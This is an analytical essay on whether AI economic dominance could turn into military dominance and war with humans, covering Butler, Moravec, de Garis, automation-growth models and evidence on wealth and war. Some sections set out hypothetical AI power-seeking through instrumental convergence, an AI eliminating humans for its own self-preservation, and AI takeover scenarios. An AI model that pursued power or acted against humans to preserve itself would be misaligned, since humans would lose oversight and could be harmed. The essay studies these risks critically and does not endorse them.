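# Would economic dominance by AI lead to military dominance and war with humans?

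## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

The argument that economic dominance by artificial intelligence (AI) would end in war with humans is a forecast about where the growth of machine ability leads. AI here means software and the machines it runs, including many copies of one model. Writers have put forward parts of the forecast since the nineteenth century. In full it has five steps:

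1. Machine capabilities grow faster than human capabilities.
2. AIs therefore come to produce most of the world's wealth and to control it.
3. That wealth becomes military force.
4. AIs act as a side, with goals of their own.
5. That side uses its force against humans.

The argument needs all five of its steps to be true, and they are separate claims even though each seems to lead to the next. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is invented, but a story made of five plausible steps is much less plausible than any single step in it.

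The argument uses several terms that need clear definitions. "AIs", in the plural, are systems that act on goals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human labour across most of the economy. Economic dominance means that AIs both produce most output and control how it is used. A power station that supplies most of a town's electricity does not dominate the town, because it doesn't control how the electricity is used. Military dominance is the ability to defeat all human forces with losses the stronger side would accept, so an AI side that could win only by losing its own data centres would not have it. Conflict means large-scale, sustained violence between organised sides, which is close to the definition of war in the philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). Peaceful rivalry over land, energy or customers is competition, even if one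 party does badly. Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals match what humans want, and a misaligned AI has goals that differ.

### Where the argument comes from

Samuel Butler, later the author of the novel *Erewhon*, stated the growth step in 1863 in roughly the form people use today. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed on 13 June that year in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he compared the "gigantic strides" from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern with the slow progress of animals and plants, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

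Butler expected machines to keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, and to treat them well, because machines would need people to build, feed and repair them. This need would last until machines could reproduce, which Butler thought remote but possible, since humans had an interest in making it happen. He had anticipated what is now a central variable in the debate, AI independence, which is the fraction of its output an AI could still produce if humans contributed nothing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a formal model around this variable, with 0 for full dependence on humans and 1 for none. The only call to war in Butler's half-joking letter is addressed to humans, whom he urged to proclaim "war to the death" at once and destroy every machine. He added that if this was already impossible, the servitude had begun.

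The economic part of the argument came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes the key passage from his book *Robot*. When the isthmus of Panama rose, Moravec wrote, placental mammals entered South America and displaced almost all the marsupials there within a few thousand years. He argued that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. "Robotic industries would compete vigorously among themselves for matter, energy, and space", and as a side effect their bidding would push prices beyond human reach. Humans who could not afford the necessities of life would be "squeezed out of existence".

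Humans die out in this passage without any attack. The robot firms bid against one another, and humans lose because they are the poorest bidders. Moravec's route to extinction requires no army, AI side or decision about humans, so it does not need the last three steps of the chain. His *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) describes a similar process, in which minds of every kind sell their work for memory and computing time, and those that cannot cover their costs "shrink and disappear" or merge with others. In a 1995 Wired interview, which Elon University keeps in its database of predictions, he said that warfare among robots would be rare because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". That remark concerns robots fighting robots and does not imply that humans would be safe. In the same interview he doubted that humanity would last long once the robots' territory, expanding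 through space, reached Earth.

Moravec allowed for delay. Real markets are not completely free, and he thought governments could tax robot industries and support people in high style, "perhaps for a long while". Whether law could do this for people whose work nobody needs is a question for later.

In *The Artilect War* (2008), Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who directed an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University, forecast a war between humans over whether to build "artilects", machines with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. The machines themselves play almost no part in the war. Cosmists want to build them, Terrans want to stop them, and Cyborgs want to become them. In his scenario, there is both economic and military pressure to build artilects, because the artificial-brain industry becomes the largest in the world and neither the American nor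 the Chinese defence ministry can risk falling behind the other. The Terrans conclude that they must kill the builders before an artilect is finished, because no human force could beat one afterwards. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves.

De Garis estimated that billions would die by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are weak evidence for that estimate. His account of the first strike is stronger, since it assumes only that the opportunity to strike is running out and that both groups can see this. He told VICE, in *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, that he rejects the "Terminator scenario" of humans against machines, because people would become alarmed before the machines became really smart.

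None of these three writers held the whole five-step argument. A more recent scenario, in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), combines several of their routes. An oligarchy of company-running AGIs gains power, and a world war breaks out between the humans who accept it and the humans who reject it. The accepting side wins with AGI help. The survivors live pleasantly while the AGIs quietly build a robot economy that has no use for people, and only then do the AGIs harvest the biosphere, including humans, for materials and fuel. The war has humans on both sides, and the later extermination is hardly a conflict in the sense defined above, because the victims no longer have any power to investigate or resist.

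### How each step can fail

Even if the growth step is false, AIs could still come to produce most output because there could be so many of them. The step would be false if machine ability levelled off at the standard of a competent professional, or if people upgraded themselves as fast as machines improved. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, includes copying in his definition of powerful AI. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the computers used to train such a model can then run millions of copies of it.

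Robots could produce nearly everything while humans still decided who got it. In Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993), total automation replaces every worker, but shareholders keep their ownership because under present law "owners remain unless they sell out". Moravec expected citizens without shares to vote themselves an income from taxes on robot firms, paid as a pension whose starting age would gradually fall towards birth. AIs could still gain military power in such a world, for instance if a government put them in charge of its weapons. Human ownership could also survive only on paper. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of Moravec's later book, describes robot corporations "owned only nominally by people", which would count as economic dominance by AIs under the definition used here.

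Wealth does not always lead to military or police power. Moravec's own model for a robot-supported society was the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers do the work that robots would do, and the only threat he saw to their stability was from poorer neighbours. AIs might likewise own most of the world's factories while human governments kept control of the armies and the police.

If AIs had both wealth and weapons but worked for two rival states and obeyed orders, those states might well go to war, and machines might do most of the killing. But the AIs would not form a side of their own, and the killing would be ordered by humans.

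An AI side could also form, arm itself and never attack. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call one such future an "alignment survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful but humanity survives because the AI's makers succeeded in giving it human values. They are sceptical that alignment will work. A misaligned side might also hold back, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. Goldstein starts from this point, since most conflicts between human groups do not end in war.

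### Why AIs would want more

The last two steps usually rest on instrumental convergence, the claim that survival and more resources help with most goals. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that runs a shipping line would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Goldstein treats this as a structural reason to expect trouble, because whatever an AI's goal, seeking more power, autonomy and resources to achieve it puts the AI at odds with humans.

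Instrumental convergence is a claim about what would be useful to an AI. It doesn't establish how hard an AI would pursue those things, or whether it would take them by force when it could buy them. Some goals are also easy to satisfy, and the argument is strongest for a goal that more resources always serve better. Mohseni uses a demanding version of this premise, in which, as an AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without bound relative to the value humans would get from it. Instrumental convergence supports only part of that premise, as Mohseni acknowledges, and the rest is an assumption.

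The standard argument is that a model trained on many varied tasks will learn that power helps with all of them and will apply that lesson in the world. Amodei objects to treating this as proof because it assumes a machine with a single, coherent, narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. His more modest worry is that AI systems behave in strange and unplanned ways, and that some of this behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. On this view, an attack on humans is a real possibility, but nobody can derive it from first principles. This position seems more defensible because people are poor at predicting what training produces.

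Self-preservation is another possible motive for war. Totschnig (2023) argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that writers on AI risk have concentrated on harm as a side effect of a badly chosen objective, and have neglected the chance that an AGI would come to see humans as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them for that reason. Even an AI with modest aims could reach that conclusion if it needed to keep running to fulfil them.

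### Three situations that the argument runs together

"AI dominance" can describe very different worlds, and the five steps do not fare equally well in each.

In one of them, AIs remain tools with no goals of their own, and whoever controls them holds the wealth and the weapons. Mohseni notes that any bargain would then be with the people in control. The passage that first unsettled Joy, which turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, describes a tiny elite that runs the large machine systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. That elite might exterminate the rest of humanity if it is ruthless, or let their numbers dwindle or keep them like domestic animals if it is humane. Amodei, who pictures powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", likewise separates the danger that the country itself is hostile from the danger that a dictator or a rogue company owns it.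 He lists economic disruption by a peaceful country as a separate problem. If AIs are tools, any war is between humans, and aligning each AI with its owner does nothing to prevent it.

In a population of independent AIs, many systems from different makers have their own goals and deal with one another as well as with people. Moravec's robot industries are an example. Members of such a population may be rich and well armed without uniting as one side, and some might prefer human partners to AI ones. Goldstein thinks the AI party's strategic position matters more than its make-up, and applies one analysis to a lone superintelligence, a swarm of identical copies, and a union or government of AIs that differ. But Goldstein gives little attention to the difficulty of uniting many AIs into one party. One contributor to the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*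 finds it plausible that a unified, fully misaligned and sufficiently powerful agent would try to take control of humanity, but thinks the outcome is hard to predict without both unity and full misalignment. A population can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In Mohseni's model, if the AI variants that keep more resources for themselves also spread faster, alignment lasts only while someone reliably penalises the misaligned ones.

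The remaining case is a single AI far ahead of everyone. It doesn't need to coordinate with other AIs, and it may not need to get rich first. Amodei lists cyber operations and influence operations among the ways his imagined country might dominate the world, and neither requires owning most of the economy. It is doubtful that "war" is the right word for a conflict with such an AI. Goldstein leaves it out of his analysis because, he argues, models of strategic conflict don't apply to humans stepping on ant-hills. The stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power widens. He studies the wide middle of the range, where AIs are strong enough to rival states but too weak to ignore them. Wealth matters most as a route to military power there, because such an AI would have to pay for that power.

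## Would machines come to produce and control most of the world's wealth?

Economists have modelled automated production for decades, and most of their models imply that machines able to do every job would end up doing most of the work. They disagree about how long this would take and what would happen to wages. There has been much less research on whether machines would control the wealth they produced. The later steps of the argument depend on this, because an AI can't buy weapons with income that belongs to somebody else.

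### From helping workers to replacing them

For two centuries people have worried that machines would make workers redundant, but for most of that time wages have risen as machines improved. The economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) presents a model in which machines first raise wages and can later lower them. In the model, jobs complement one another, so doing one job better makes the others more valuable. A computer that runs a firm's payroll cheaply, for example, makes the firm's engineers worth more. But a computer will also replace an engineer once it is the cheaper way to do the job. While computers do few jobs, the first effect is larger and wages rise. Once they do most jobs, the replacement effect can become larger and wages can fall.

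In the simplest version, output Y is

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. Doubling the number of ordinary computers, for example, raises output by only 1.4 per cent. Labour is the sum of human workers and machine workers, and at first there are no machine workers because they cost too much. Hanson assumed that population grows 1.5 per cent a year, that technology improves 1 per cent a year and that computer prices halve every two years. Output then grows 4.3 per cent a year and doubles in 16 years.

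Once machine workers become cheap enough to be worth buying, investors divide their money between them and ordinary computers until both earn the same return. Humans compete with machine workers for the same jobs, so they earn the same wage, which falls with the price of computers, by about half every two years. Meanwhile, output grows 45 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months.

The jump from 4.3 to 45 per cent comes from one formula:

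growth = (technology growth + human labour's exponent × population growth + computers' exponent × rate of fall in computer prices) / (1 − capital's exponent − computers' exponent)

Before the change, this is (0.010 + 0.004 + 0.007) / 0.48. Afterwards, labour's exponent of 0.25 applies to computers, and the figure becomes (0.010 + 0.094) / 0.23. The numerator grows about fivefold because computers get cheaper much faster than the human population grows. The denominator roughly halves because output can now be used to make more workers, who produce more output.

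Almost all of this acceleration depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling once machines had taken over, the same formula would give 0.010 / 0.23, which is 4.3 per cent again. Hanson deliberately assumed diminishing returns, so that doubling all the workers, factories and computers together raises output by only about 70 per cent. Under that assumption, an economy can't get rich quickly just by adding more of the same inputs. Whether the real economy has such diminishing returns is one of the main disagreements in this literature.

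To check whether the result depended on machines arriving all at once, Hanson also modelled computers taking over jobs one at a time, starting where the human advantage is smallest. If that advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th, machines could go from doing 25 per cent of job types to 75 per cent in four years, provided output per person grew 22 per cent a year. A lasting preference for human service changes the result more. If customers keep paying for waiters and nurses because they are human, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise with output.

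### What a worker would be worth

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe the path to full automation by breaking work into small tasks and ranking them by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of machines. Automation lowers pay by crowding workers into fewer tasks, while the accumulation of machines raises it by making the remaining human tasks more valuable.

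In one example, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Wages rise at an increasing rate until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. They start to fall at around 83 per cent, and by 91 per cent they have lost about 85 per cent of their value. Workers in that economy would get their largest pay rises shortly before the collapse, so rising wages today are poor evidence that wages won't fall later.

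A collapse in wages isn't inevitable in Korinek and Suh's model. Wages can rise forever if human tasks can be unlimitedly complex and enough of them are very complex. If a sudden burst of automation leaves many hard tasks for humans, wages crash and then recover as capital catches up. But if machines eventually master everything humans can do, wages collapse however much people save. They simulate full automation in 20 years and in five, and find growth about ten times faster than in their business-as-usual case.

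In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo shows that wages in every occupation are eventually capped by the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. Suppose the computing needed to do a bookkeeper's work rents for $4 an hour. No firm would pay a human bookkeeper more than that, because it could rent the computing instead. But the wage wouldn't fall to zero, because computing is scarce and a bookkeeper who does the work frees $4 worth of it each hour for something else. The cap applies even to occupations that nobody bothers to automate, because automating them would become worthwhile if pay rose above it.

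Output in this economy is proportional to the sum of all computing and all human work, with human work measured by the amount of computing needed to replace it. The human contribution stays roughly fixed while computing grows, so labour's share of income tends to zero even if wages never fall. Nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers.

One objection is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by specialising even if one is better at everything. Economics writer Noah Smith, whose view Mohseni summarises, argues that most people might keep well-paid jobs because the amount of AI is limited and it is more valuable in other work. Restrepo replies that this division of labour can't last when one partner keeps growing. If humans kept some essential job, such as maintaining power lines, a machine economy a hundred times larger would still have the same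 number of line workers, and automating their work would be worth almost any price. Smith himself allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, it could be profitable to starve humans to make more AI.

It is less clear that workers would be poorer than they are now. Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If they didn't, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no computing at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages for a given stock of capital are the same with no automation as with full automation, and the collapse is measured from a peak at partial automation. Today's workers already use a lot of machinery, so both results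 allow their wages to fall a great deal.

Restrepo's proof also fails if production needs something else that is scarce, such as land, because people in the zone would have to outbid the machine economy for it. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed stock of minerals could eventually stop growth and make the fall in wages worse. Hanson notes that wages could drop below what a human needs to live if machines cost less than that to run. Moravec's prediction that robot firms would price humans out of existence therefore requires cheap machine labour, competition between humans and machines for the same things, and continued scarcity of those things.

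### When machine output would overtake human output

If human output and machine output each grow at a steady rate, the time until they are equal is

t = ln(human output / machine output) / (difference in log growth rates)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a log growth rate is the logarithm of the factor by which output multiplies in a year. Suppose machine output starts at 1 per cent of human output and human output grows 2 per cent a year. The top of the fraction is ln(100), or 4.61. If machine output grows 2.5-fold a year, the bottom is ln(2.5) − ln(1.02), or 0.90, and the crossing comes after about five years.

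| Growth of machine output | Years to cross from a 1% start | Years to cross from a 0.1% start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 61 | 91 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 5 | 8 |
| 4.6-fold a year | 3 | 5 |

The starting share and the 10 per cent growth rate are invented. The two faster rates are estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold over the same year. The difference is mostly because newer chips run agents more efficiently. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

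At high growth rates, the starting share hardly matters. A starting share one-tenth the size delays the crossing by less than three years at 2.5-fold growth, but by 30 years at 10 per cent. A forecast made this way therefore depends mostly on the growth rate, and the growth rate of computing is the wrong one to use if output grows at a different speed.

In Hanson's formula, doubling the number of computers while humans still do the jobs raises output by 1.4 per cent. Doubling it after machines have taken over the jobs raises output by about 21 per cent, if factories and other capital stay the same. Extra computing also goes to less valuable tasks once the most valuable ones are done. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models,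 and billions using cheaper ones. These agents could work more hours than all American knowledge workers combined, but the hours would be worth little if there isn't work for the agents to do, a question raised in the rest of the paper's title.

Comparing the raw computing power of machines and human brains also gives a much later date. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers and 10^15 to 10^18 for one brain. Eight billion brains would then have between 8,000 and 8 million times the computing power of all computers, which would take 10 to 17 years to catch up if their power grew 2.5-fold a year. The calculation is crude, since a brain's computing power is no better a measure of output than a chip's, but it shows how much the five-year figure depends on the assumed 1 per cent starting point.

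Human and machine output also cannot always be separated. When a radiologist and an image-reading program produce a diagnosis that neither could have made alone, there is no correct way to split the credit. In Restrepo's model, output becomes a simple sum of human and machine contributions only after machines can do all the essential work, so before then the crossing time is at best a rough guide.

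### What would slow the machine economy down

Restrepo divides work by whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, must grow with the economy, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, which may include crafts and hospitality, can stay at its present scale while everything else grows. Machines that are excellent at supplementary work but poor at one kind of bottleneck work would add little to total growth.

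Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks the last few tasks would matter less than this suggests. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At Binder's central growth rate, however, that would take only a little over four years, and the remaining tasks would then hold the economy back unless engineers had automated them. He expects engineers to automate them in time.

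That growth rate comes from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder asked how fast the economy could grow if robots and chips replaced its workers and it used its output to build more factories, machines and robots. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, because extra factories are useless without extra people to staff them. An economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months.

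Forethought, a research organisation, had written about an "industrial explosion" in 2025. Binder's version needs no new technology, whereas Hanson's fast growth comes mostly from falling computer prices. This is because in Binder's calculation an economy with twice as much of everything produces twice as much, while Hanson assumed it would produce less. Binder defends this on the grounds that natural resources are a small part of the economy. Mining is about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its costs would hardly slow growth. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would push the doubling time closer to two years. The argument works well for minerals but less well for permits, local opposition and land near existing power lines, which input-output tables don't measure.

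The doubling rate is also for an economy that already has its robots. Binder finds that, starting from today's factories, total output would take several years to double and electricity generation would take about four years. Investors would bid up the price of machine tools and the wages of construction workers, and more humans might work in factories during the boom than before it.

Robots are further behind than software. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025 and that production is doubling every six months. Current supply chains for the high-precision gear reducers used in joints limit production to about 500,000 robots a year, which manufacturers would reach in two and a half years at the present pace. Production of all types of robot doubles about every three years. If machine output grew at that rate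 from the 1 per cent starting point, it would take 22 years to overtake human output.

Demand for robots could rise sharply if AI became good enough to control them. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. So past growth in robot production may be little help in predicting its growth after AGI, although it is a reasonable guide to the years before.

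Energy, chips and money would limit growth sooner. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Li and Bye say the component limiting AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies can borrow, but computing can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long unless its revenue grows quickly too.

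### Where things stood in late 2026

So far AI has affected economic statistics mainly through construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effects of the stock market boom. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

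Labour's share of income has fallen, as the models predict. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. But in Restrepo's model the share falls because output grows much faster than wages, and output per hour isn't growing that fast. A share just under half could come from high profits in ordinary firms. If the share kept falling while productivity growth rose to 5 or 10 per cent, that would be much better evidence that machines were replacing workers on a large scale.

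AI companies are a better place to look for early signs, since their work is mostly software. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

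AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, Decrypt reported in October, but the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind leader, was more optimistic in an interview that The News International covered in November, and called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two companies measure different things, so their figures may not conflict as much as they seem to. Both are consistent with bottlenecks, since 45 times as much code has not meant 45 times as much progress when people still have to choose the experiments and computers still have to run them.

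Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest recent case for slower effects in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as proving a theorem, and on open-ended tasks. Most jobs involve a good deal of open-ended work.

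Binder answers the point about organisations by arguing that AGI would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like a new tool, and that a few years' delay matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is convincing for an AI that a firm could give a job to as it would a new employee, but it doesn't apply to current systems, which Binder himself says are not close to AGI. The evidence of 2026 therefore supports Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan about the present, but leaves open what would happen if AI became able to do the open-ended tasks. Slow change would also give governments more time to decide who owns the machines.

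### Who would own the output, and who would control it

AIs legally own nothing today. The income from their work goes to the people and companies that own or rent the machines, and ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Human shareholders, many of them investing through pension funds, own those companies.

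Humans who kept their capital could do very well even if wages became negligible. Suppose an average household gets $50,000 a year from work and $50,000 from capital, and that output then grows tenfold while labour's share falls to nothing. If the household keeps its fraction of all capital, its income rises from $100,000 to $1 million. A household with a tenth as much capital goes from $55,000 to $100,000, and one with no capital goes from $50,000 to almost nothing. This is why economists who expect wages to collapse tend to worry more about distribution than about poverty in general. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource like land and sharing out its returns.

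Keeping a fixed fraction of capital is hard because it depends on how much other owners save. Binder's figures imply that capital doubles in 12 months if its owner reinvests everything and in 20 months if its owner spends half. If those rates held for individual portfolios, after five years the owner who reinvested everything would have 32 times their original capital and the owner who spent half would have eight times. The second owner would be much richer than before, but their capital would have fallen by three-quarters relative to the first owner's. Human families have to spend some of their income, while a company run by machines might have few expenses that aren't investments.

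Machines can also gain control of wealth that humans still own. The most ordinary way is for owners to delegate management to them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by Zhong of how a firm should order the people and machines that handle a decision. Each gets a score, which is the chance of correcting an existing error divided by the chance of introducing a new one, and whoever has the highest score should go last. For example, a manager who corrects 30 per cent of errors and introduces them 10 per cent of the time scores 3, while an AI that corrects 60 per cent and introduces them 5 per cent of the time scores 12. A firm that gave this manager the final say would make more mistakes than competitors that gave it to the AI. Hadfield and Koh think humans will probably make the final decisions for now, but they don't consider this inevitable.

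Owners can delegate decisions without losing control. Shareholders of large companies leave nearly every decision to managers, and they more or less keep control because they can dismiss those managers. The power to dismiss AI managers would be much less useful if the owners couldn't tell good work from bad, or if every available replacement was a copy of the same model. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of one agent in many firms would make the same mistakes at the same time. Replacing one copy with another would therefore fix very little.

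Firms run entirely by AI would take this further. Hadfield and Koh argue that many limits on the size of human firms, such as slow communication and employees who shirk, may not apply to AI agents. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few giant firms operating across many industries. Human shareholders might still own these firms, but if one stopped responding to its owners, customers, workers and regulators would have fewer independent firms to turn to.

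Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which humans lose everything without any change in the law or any plan by an AI. The machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the others, and buyers can't always tell them apart from machines that work as intended. The mutants spread until the whole economy consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on buyers remaining unable to spot the mutants, which seems doubtful once whole factories have stopped delivering anything. Still, the model shows that prices alone don't guarantee that an automated economy will serve people.

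Legal rights would be the most direct way for AIs to gain control of wealth, and courts might have practical reasons to grant those rights. Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to assign liability when an AI agent breaks a contract. Lawmakers could require every agent to have a registered human or company that is liable for its actions. But courts are reluctant to hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an agent told only to "make $1 million" may take many such actions. Alternatively, the law could let AIs sue and be sued, as corporations can. An AI would then need to own and control assets that a court could seize.

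Lawmakers who chose that route to protect the AI's customers would also have given AIs the right to own property. People disagree about whether such rights would make humans safer in other ways, but their economic effect would depend on what else the law allowed. If an AI could hold only a fixed deposit against damages, it would never own much. If it could keep its profits and invest them, then, like the owner who reinvests everything, it could increase its share of the world's capital for as long as its returns were at least as good as everyone else's.

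## How far has economic strength decided wars between humans?

Owning most of the world's wealth would help AIs in a war only if they could turn that wealth into force. In human wars, armies from richer countries usually fight better, and the richer coalition won both world wars. But rich states have also lost to much poorer opponents, and some have hardly armed.

### Richer armies in battle

*Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley 2010) tested whether economic development makes armies fight better. Beckley reused Biddle and Long's data set of 381 battles fought since 1900. Their paper, *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, had credited the success of democratic armies to educated soldiers, good relations between generals and governments, and Western culture. Beckley suspected these traits mattered mainly because rich countries tend to have them.

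He measured the outcome of each battle by the loss-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. An attacker that loses 500 soldiers and inflicts 1,000 casualties scores 0.5. The economic variable was the attacker's income per person divided by the sum of the two sides' incomes per person. It had a coefficient of −1.89 on the logarithm of the ratio, with a standard error of 0.58, in a regression on 223 of the battles that controlled for troop numbers, weapons, education, religion, democracy and recent coups. If an attacker goes from being as rich per person as the defender to being three times as rich, its share of income rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and its loss-exchange ratio falls by about 38 per cent, assuming the logarithm is a natural one.

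Once Beckley included income, education no longer had a significant effect, and neither did the advantages Biddle and Long had found for Western culture. In a further test, military spending per soldier made no significant difference. Beckley argues that a developed economy supplies things a defence budget can't quickly buy, such as reliable equipment, spare parts, technicians and competent managers. Fascist Italy outspent Britain, France and the United States on defence in the mid-1930s, yet entered the Second World War with biplanes that flew at half the speed of Allied aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks could destroy Iraq's Soviet-designed T-72s from up to 3,700 metres, while Iraqi rounds fired from within 500 metres often failed to damage an American tank.

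Beckley concludes that development is the primary cause of military effectiveness, but his regressions don't support so strong a claim. Adding income per person to his model raised the share of variation in battle outcomes that it explained from 42 to only 46 per cent. When he measured development by energy use or steel production instead of income, the effect disappeared once he controlled for religion. There is stronger evidence that richer armies tend to fight better, since the same pattern appears in a separate data set of whole wars.

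Loss-exchange ratios measure an army's quality, not its size. Beckley quotes an old Finnish saying: each Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, but what happens when the eleventh Russian shows up? He wants a measure of power that combines quantity with quality. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he argues that gross domestic product (GDP) and population are misleading because they leave out a country's liabilities, including the cost of supporting its people. His index multiplies GDP by GDP per person, which is a stand-in for military efficiency, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*.

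In 1850, Britain's GDP was half of India's, but its income per person was four times as high. GDP alone would make India twice as powerful, while the index makes Britain twice as powerful, and Britain ruled India. The index would be hard to apply to AIs, because nobody knows what should count as one person in a population of copies. The idea behind it is easier to apply. An economy has more to spend on war if its workers cost little to keep, and machine workers might cost very little.

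### Why the weaker side wins half of all wars

The materially weaker side has won about half of all modern wars, according to several studies that Beckley cites. If so, knowing which side was richer or larger would not help predict who wins a war. It could still help predict who prevails in a dispute, because wars are a biased sample of disputes. A government that expects to be crushed usually gives way before a war starts, and those that fight tend to have some reason to think they can win, such as greater determination.

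This selection effect means that the record of wars understates the influence of wealth, because it leaves out the disputes that wealth settled without fighting. It also means that a very large economic gap might produce few wars, because the weaker side would give in. That would be bad for humans if they were the weaker side, but it would not be a conflict in the sense used here.

Wealth also has to be turned into military strength before it can win a war. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and relative military capability as predictors of victory in wars between states, and found that military capability was the strongest and most consistent of the three. States with greater capability were more likely to win whether or not they were also wealthier.

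### The world wars

In the Second World War, rich states had both the reason and the time to turn nearly all their resources into military power. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the GDP of the two coalitions at several points.

| Comparison | Allied GDP divided by Axis GDP |
|---|---|
| Britain and France against Germany, Italy and Japan, 1938 | 0.7 |
| The same alliances with their empires and smaller members, 1938 | 1.4 |
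| All territory each side controlled in 1942, at 1938 incomes | 1.3 |
| Great powers including the United States and Soviet Union, 1938 | 2.4 |
| The same great powers, 1941 | 2.0 |
| The same great powers, 1944 | 3.3 |

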